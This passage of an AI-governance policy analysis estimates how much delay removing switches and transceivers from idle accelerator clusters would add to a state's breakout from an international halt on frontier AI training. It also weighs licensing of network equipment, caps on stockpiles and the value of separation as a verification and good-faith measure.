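Suppose replacement takes 12 weeks, installation 3 and the other work 4. If the parts are stored in a neutral country and the state would need a year to get them back, separation adds 11 weeks (12 + 3 − 4). More guards or a stronger vault would not increase the delay, because the state would replace the parts rather than retrieve them. If the parts are in a depot on the state's own territory that soldiers could empty in a week, separation adds nothing (1 + 3 − 4 = 0). Stronger custody therefore adds delay only until retrieval takes as long as replacement.

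A stock of spares has a similar effect. It cuts the replacement time to zero, so the added delay becomes I − R, or zero if that is negative. With the same figures, the added delay is zero. If the cluster had been serving finished models until the day of the breach and needed only one week of other work, the added delay would be two weeks, all of it for installation. An order placed long enough before the breach has the same effect as a stock.

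### Other work and installation

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long a large idle cluster takes to restart, so R is an assumption. Four weeks is a reasonable middle value. A cluster that never stopped serving models might need one week, and one that inspectors had kept switched off for years might need eight or more, because the owner would have to find every failed accelerator and power supply.

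Installation time is also an assumption, but it can be estimated from the work involved. Suppose a technician needs two minutes per transceiver end to clean the fibre connector, plug in the transceiver and check the link; three hours to mount and configure a switch; and an hour to fix a faulty end. Suppose also that 1 in 100 ends is faulty. The textbook 400G network for 100,000 accelerators has 600,000 ends and 3,900 switches, so installation would take about 38,000 hours, or 19 days for a crew of 250 working eight hours a day. The network for 8,192 accelerators has 32,768 ends and 192 switches, which would take about 2,000 hours, or five days for a crew of 50. Rounded up, I is three weeks for the large cluster and one week for the small one.

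### Three states and two clusters

Replacement time varies far more than R or I, both between states and between cluster sizes. The values below are based on 2026 delivery times where available and are guesses otherwise.

The first state has its own transceiver industry and the legal power to put its order ahead of everyone else's. For 8,192 accelerators it needs only 192 switches, which a large domestic cloud company might have in a warehouse, so one or two weeks is plausible. The high value of seven weeks is the longest wait Vitex quotes for modules. For 100,000 accelerators, the switches take longest. The state might find them domestically in two weeks, or need 12 weeks if it can take a tenth of the world's fast switches. If it has to order new switch chips from an existing design, the wait is 39 weeks, with six months in the chip factory and three more for assembly.

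A state that buys on the world market has money but no industry it can order to produce for it. For the small cluster, the low value is four weeks, Vitex's shortest wait, and the middle value assumes a new customer waits three months for switches. The high value, 30 weeks, is weakly supported. *Top Optical Transceiver Manufacturers in 2026*, a page on a module seller's website, mentions waits of more than 30 weeks for some types during the shortage of 2023 and 2024. For the large cluster, a buyer who secured a tenth of fast switches would wait 12 weeks. With 5 percent of switches and 1 percent of transceivers, the wait is about 25 weeks, or 50 if world transceiver output is at the low end of the estimates.

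A state cut off from the main makers has to smuggle, buy used equipment or strip its own data centres. It might collect enough old 100G parts for the small cluster in four weeks to a year. Guesses for the large cluster run from half a year to three years, which is how long it could take to build an industry. Telecom equipment would not save much time, because it is scarce too. Fierce Network's *Ciena’s optical orders soar* quotes an executive at Ciena, an American maker of long-distance optical systems, as saying the company was "essentially sold out". Few states in this position would have 100,000 accelerators to reconnect, unless they had bought them before the embargo.

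The table assumes the store is secure enough that replacing the equipment is always quicker than retrieving it, so it shows the most delay that separation could add. Each cell lists the low, middle and high values in weeks.

| State | Accelerators | Replacement time | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own transceiver industry | 8,192 | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0 / 0 / 4 |
| Own transceiver industry | 100,000 | 2 / 12 / 39 | 1 / 11 / 38 |
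| Buys on the world market | 8,192 | 4 / 13 / 30 | 1 / 10 / 27 |
| Buys on the world market | 100,000 | 12 / 25 / 50 | 11 / 24 / 49 |
| Cut off from the main makers | 8,192 | 4 / 17 / 52 | 1 / 14 / 49 |
| Cut off from the main makers | 100,000 | 26 / 52 / 156 | 25 / 51 / 155 |

Separation causes the longest delays for the states that matter least to a halt. The United States and China have the largest clusters, and both resemble the first state, though each lacks some parts. Separation would not delay them on a small cluster and would delay them by perhaps three months on a large one.

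### Which input matters most

Take the middle case of the world-market buyer with 100,000 accelerators, where separation adds 24 weeks, and change one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement time | 12 to 50 weeks | 11 to 49 weeks |
| Other work (R) | 1 to 8 weeks | 27 to 20 weeks |
| Installation (I) | 2 to 6 weeks | 23 to 27 weeks |
| Orders placed before the breach | 0 to 25 weeks early | 24 to 0 weeks |

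Errors in R and I change the estimated delay by a few weeks, while replacement time changes it by most of a year. A buyer who plans ahead can eliminate the delay.

The halt could also shorten replacement time by leaving a surplus of parts. The world-market buyer might then wait two weeks for delivery instead of 25, and separation would add one week for the large cluster and none for the small one. The 24-week figure reflects the 2026 shortage, so a negotiator should not use it in a plan for 2030.

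### Starting with part of the cluster

The formula counts the weeks until the whole network is running, but a state with suitable network cards could start sooner by building a single 100G plane, which takes about 590 switches. Each of the 100,000 network cards would still need its own module, and the switches would need another 75,000, for a total of 175,000 instead of 600,000. At 1 percent of world output, those modules would arrive in about seven weeks, and the switches sooner. The added delay would fall from 24 weeks to six, but the state would have to accept slower training on a 100G network and lay new cables for the planes.

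It could also connect the cluster in twelve blocks, each a separate two-tier network of 8,192 accelerators. Together they would need about 2,300 switches and 393,000 transceiver ends. At the same rate of delivery, the last block would be ready after 16 weeks, and the average wait per accelerator would be eight weeks. The blocks could train one model by exchanging updates infrequently, although on Epoch AI's extrapolation twelve groups would need about 1.6 times as much computation as one. Or each block could work on a smaller model or on reinforcement learning, with very little loss.

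For a buyer who accepts a worse network at first, the useful delay on a large cluster is closer to two months than six.

### What the weeks are worth

Whether two months is long depends on what the halt forbids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It lists an Nvidia H100 at 989 trillion operations per second. If 8,192 H100s achieve 40 percent of that rate, they cross the limit in under four days. The restart then takes up almost all of the breakout time, so adding ten weeks to a four-week restart more than triples the breakout time.

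A training run on the scale of Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, would take the same 8,192 accelerators almost five years, so ten more weeks would add little. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 21 weeks. Four weeks of other work would bring the breakout time to 25 weeks, and an 11-week delay would extend it to 36. Newer accelerators shorten the run and make the delay a larger share of the total.

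Other governments need time to notice a breach, decide whether it matters and respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an economic model of a pause between a leading country and a follower, compares that time with the time the follower would need to catch up by cheating. Even a follower that complies keeps adding computing power during the pause, so its catch-up time shrinks. In the calibrated model it falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

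Suppose the follower starts cheating after one year and the leader takes ten months to respond. The follower catches up in 8.61 months, before the leader responds. If separation adds 11 weeks (about two and a half months), catching up takes just over 11 months and the leader responds in time. Eleven weeks would offset about nine months of the shrinkage in the model. But separation adds this delay only if the follower orders its parts after it starts cheating. If it ordered them during its year of compliance, it would still catch up in 8.61 months.

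For comparison, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving such an agreement. Finke bases the figure on construction times. The fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale takes 12. He wants signatories to have time to stay ahead of an outsider that has obtained the chips and is starting to build. On the middle estimates, separation would delay a state with its own industry by less than four months. But the state could not ignore this delay as it could a notice period, because it can't train on a network that has not arrived.

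### Replacing accelerators instead

Negotiators could get a longer delay by removing the accelerators. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain that makes them, a country might need "a decade or more" to rebuild. They don't recommend doing this, because they think monitoring is good enough and want people to be able to keep using existing AI models.

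If the chip factories stayed open, accelerators would be easier to replace than that estimate implies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so 100,000 of them is 0.5 percent of the stock, about the same share as the cluster's transceivers are of one year's transceiver output. Making a new accelerator from an existing design takes roughly four to six months, and packaging capacity is scarce. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that even after the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, delivery dates would depend partly on how early the companies had booked packaging.

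The bigger difference is that most proposals for a halt would have inspectors follow every new accelerator from the factory to a declared data centre, whereas nobody has proposed following every transceiver. A state could not quietly buy 100,000 more accelerators under such a system. Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking accelerators feasible because TSMC makes almost all the advanced chips and does most of the packaging, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Price matters less, but it also makes the network easier to replace, since the accelerators cost more than five times as much as the network that joins them.

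Sealing accelerators also takes away the owner's inference capacity, which separation would mostly preserve. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the choice as an open research question and lists dismantling data centres, chips or chip factories as possible ways to lengthen breakout time. It also warns that a state with AI systems that can automate AI research might break out very quickly even with little computing power. The accelerators and switches in one cluster would not be the main concern with such a state.

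### What the draft treaty controls

If replacement time is what matters, a halt could try to lengthen it by controlling sales. Current thinking is far from that, as the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted shows. Its Article II defines "AI hardware" as all computer hardware for training and running AI, including networking equipment, power supplies and cooling as well as chips. This broad definition matters mostly for enforcement. If inspectors can't establish how a site is using its AI hardware, the owner must switch it off. The treaty's council, initially the United States and China, may require a violator to give up its AI hardware, and as a last resort other states may disable or destroy it.

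The rules for data centres also cover network equipment. Each state must register its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, including their interconnects, and update the register at least every 90 days. The treaty's technical body may cap the bandwidth between chips. Removing the switches would not exempt a cluster from these rules, because chips in the same place count as a covered cluster even if they are not connected.

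Article VI, on production, is much narrower. Inspectors would monitor the making of high-bandwidth memory and logic chips, as well as testing, packaging and assembly. The article also covers "relevant hardware", but leaves the definition to an annex that nobody has written. The commentary suggests starting with memory, logic chips, packaging, server assembly and lithography machines, but does not mention switches or transceivers.

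A rule on ordinary chips comes closer. The draft defines an "advanced computer chip" as one made on a 28-nanometre process or finer, which would include the switch chips in modern switches and probably the signal processors in fast transceivers. Sales of such chips to outsiders would need authorisation, but sales between members would not. A member planning to break the agreement could therefore lawfully buy every switch it needed before doing so. The rule would not cover indium phosphide lasers, which contain no such chip.

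Separation is aimed at a state that leaves without giving the required 12 months' notice. A state that gives notice must hand over its large clusters or make them permanently unusable during those 12 months, so it has no accelerators left to reconnect.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that five would restrict the bandwidth or latency between chips. But their table of measures against uncontrolled acquisition lists chips, chip-making equipment and cloud access, not network equipment. They reason that if every accelerator sits in a monitored building, it doesn't matter what the owner buys. That holds while inspectors are in the building, but breakout begins when the state expels them, and by then it has already made its purchases.

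### Licences for large sales

Governments could respond by licensing network equipment as well. They have already tried exempting small orders and scrutinising large ones. The US "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which the government withdrew before it took effect, would have let buyers in many countries order up to 1,700 H100-equivalents without a licence. According to Steptoe's *The diffusion rule is retired but AI remains in geopolitical crosshairs*, some former officials suggested lowering the limit to perhaps 500 so that the government could oversee more shipments.

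An equivalent limit for transceivers would be about 10,000 modules, since a textbook three-tier network has six transceiver ends per accelerator. If the industry ships 63 million fast modules a year, at most about 6,200 sales a year could exceed that size. A licensing office could process that many. With the lower limit, equivalent to 3,000 modules, there could be up to 21,000 sales.

A state could evade the 10,000-module limit by splitting 600,000 modules into about 60 orders, which several distributors and a few shell companies could place within a month. Buyers of accelerators can split orders too, but inspectors who track each chip would eventually ask where it had gone. Tracking each of 63 million modules a year is a much larger job. Even for accelerators, Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them.

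Switch chips are a better target than transceivers. At the upper-limit price of $160,000 each, the $7 billion that buyers spent on fast switches in one quarter of 2026 would have bought about 44,000 switches, or 175,000 a year. The true number is higher because actual prices are lower, but it is still a tiny fraction of the number of transceivers. Four American companies design most of the chips. Inspectors could register each chip at the packaging stage, much as the draft treaty plans for accelerators, and member states could extend the rule on advanced chips to cover sales among themselves.

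If the controls worked perfectly, they would move a world-market buyer into the cut-off rows of the table. On the middle estimates, separation would add 51 weeks instead of 24 for a large cluster, and 14 instead of 10 for a small one. The controls would do much less against the United States and China, which both have switch-chip designers at home. Scher and Thiergart similarly think that shared export controls on AI chips would be hard to make robust against a member that later decides to break the agreement.

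Licensing would place a considerable burden on ordinary users. Every large cloud and telephone company buys switches with these chips for work unrelated to AI, and each would need a licence that a foreign government might delay. Allowing sales by default and refusing only suspicious ones would reduce this burden, but someone would again have to recognise suspicious orders.

### Bulk orders as a warning

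In 2026, an analyst watching shipments would assume an order for 600,000 modules was for another data centre, since Meta alone reportedly receives that many 400G equivalents in about ten days. In *From 800G to 1.6T*, Ximen, a sales executive at the transceiver maker Applied Optoelectronics, calls 800G "the working assumption for any serious AI infrastructure build".

Networks that join accelerators dominate the market for data-centre switches, according to Dell'Oro figures in Cisco (2026). If a halt removed most of that demand, few buyers would have an innocent reason to order thousands of the fastest switches, so a large order would stand out. Module orders would remain harder to interpret, partly because 400G has spread to other uses. Nokia says it is now mainstream in telecom networks (Fierce Network, *Optical transmission vendors predict high demand for 400G, 800G in 2026*), though those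 links use different optics from the ones inside a data centre. A state could also buy from brokers clearing surplus stock, who do not ask buyers many questions.

Inspectors would learn more from where the equipment goes. A thousand new switches at a telephone exchange mean little, but in a building next to 100,000 idle accelerators they are evidence that a state is preparing to use those accelerators. The draft treaty already includes a register of interconnects, which states could widen to cover all network equipment stored at or near a declared site. But a careful state would store its purchases elsewhere, and inspectors would get no warning from the register until the equipment reached the site.

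### Limits on stockpiles

Scher and colleagues would let their treaty's council cap yearly AI chip production so that no member could build up a surplus and break out quickly. Spares complicate a similar limit on transceivers, because any cap has to allow for them.

Meta and Amazon together reportedly buy about 16.5 million modules a year. If the rules let owners hold spares equal to 2 percent of their installed modules, the two companies could legally hold 330,000 spares after one year of purchases. That is more than the 229,000 modules needed for the thin 400G network for 100,000 accelerators.

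Negotiators could set the allowance lower, at perhaps 0.5 percent, and make owners return a failed module before receiving a new one. That would reduce the two companies' legal stock to about 80,000 after one year of purchases, enough for two clusters of 8,192 but not for a large one. Inspectors would also have to search spare-parts rooms across a country for a component the size of a finger.

A cap on idle switches would again be more practical than a cap on idle modules, and harder to evade, because each switch fills a shelf in a rack and an owner has little reason to keep in reserve the thousands that a large cluster needs. The cap would not cover switches in use in other data centres.

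### Separation as a sign of good faith

Even if separation adds no delay, it forces a state to do physical work that other governments can see. An owner with an intact network can switch a cluster from serving models to training them by changing the software, and only meters on the power or the network would reveal it. If the sockets are empty, the owner has to bring in hundreds of thousands of parts and send technicians through the halls for about three weeks. Even if the state secretly bought every part years before, it still has to install them in a building with cameras, and expelling the inspectors first would also warn other governments.

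Three weeks is long enough for other governments to ask about unexplained work in a data centre and get an answer or a refusal. Under the draft treaty, a state must acknowledge a question about its conduct within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, which would leave two weeks before the network was complete. Less time would remain with a small cluster or the first block of a large one, which technicians could connect in about a week.

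Separation also restrains companies. An AI developer that wanted to evade the halt without its government's help could not requisition a network, so it would have to order one commercially and wait as long as any other customer. Its government could also see the order. For a government worried about its own laboratories, this may be the most useful effect of separation.

Separation is also ready to use, since it needs technicians, seals and a warehouse. Scher and Thiergart found that most of the verification methods they examined still needed years of research. They also note that equipment in the wrong place is easy to check, since AI chips stacked on a table are obviously not running anything. An empty switch rack is just as easy to check. Scher and colleagues outline a path to their treaty that starts with declarations, hotlines and advance notice of large training runs, with verification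 tests later. Each side could separate one cluster during the early stages, which would give inspectors experience without either side giving up much.

Sceptics can answer that handing over network equipment is weak evidence of good faith, because a cheating government could do it almost as easily as an honest one. A government with a second network hidden in a warehouse loses nothing by handing over the first, and the second costs little compared with the accelerators. If other governments took the full vault as proof of a long breakout time, they might relax the monitoring that would have caught the cheat.

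Withholding transceivers and switches would be more credible if the state also declared all its spare network equipment and allowed inspections to check the declaration. A state with a hidden stock would then have to make a false declaration, which a whistleblower or a single surprise inspection could expose. Honest states would lose some privacy over their inventories, and inspectors would need access to warehouses that have never held an AI chip.
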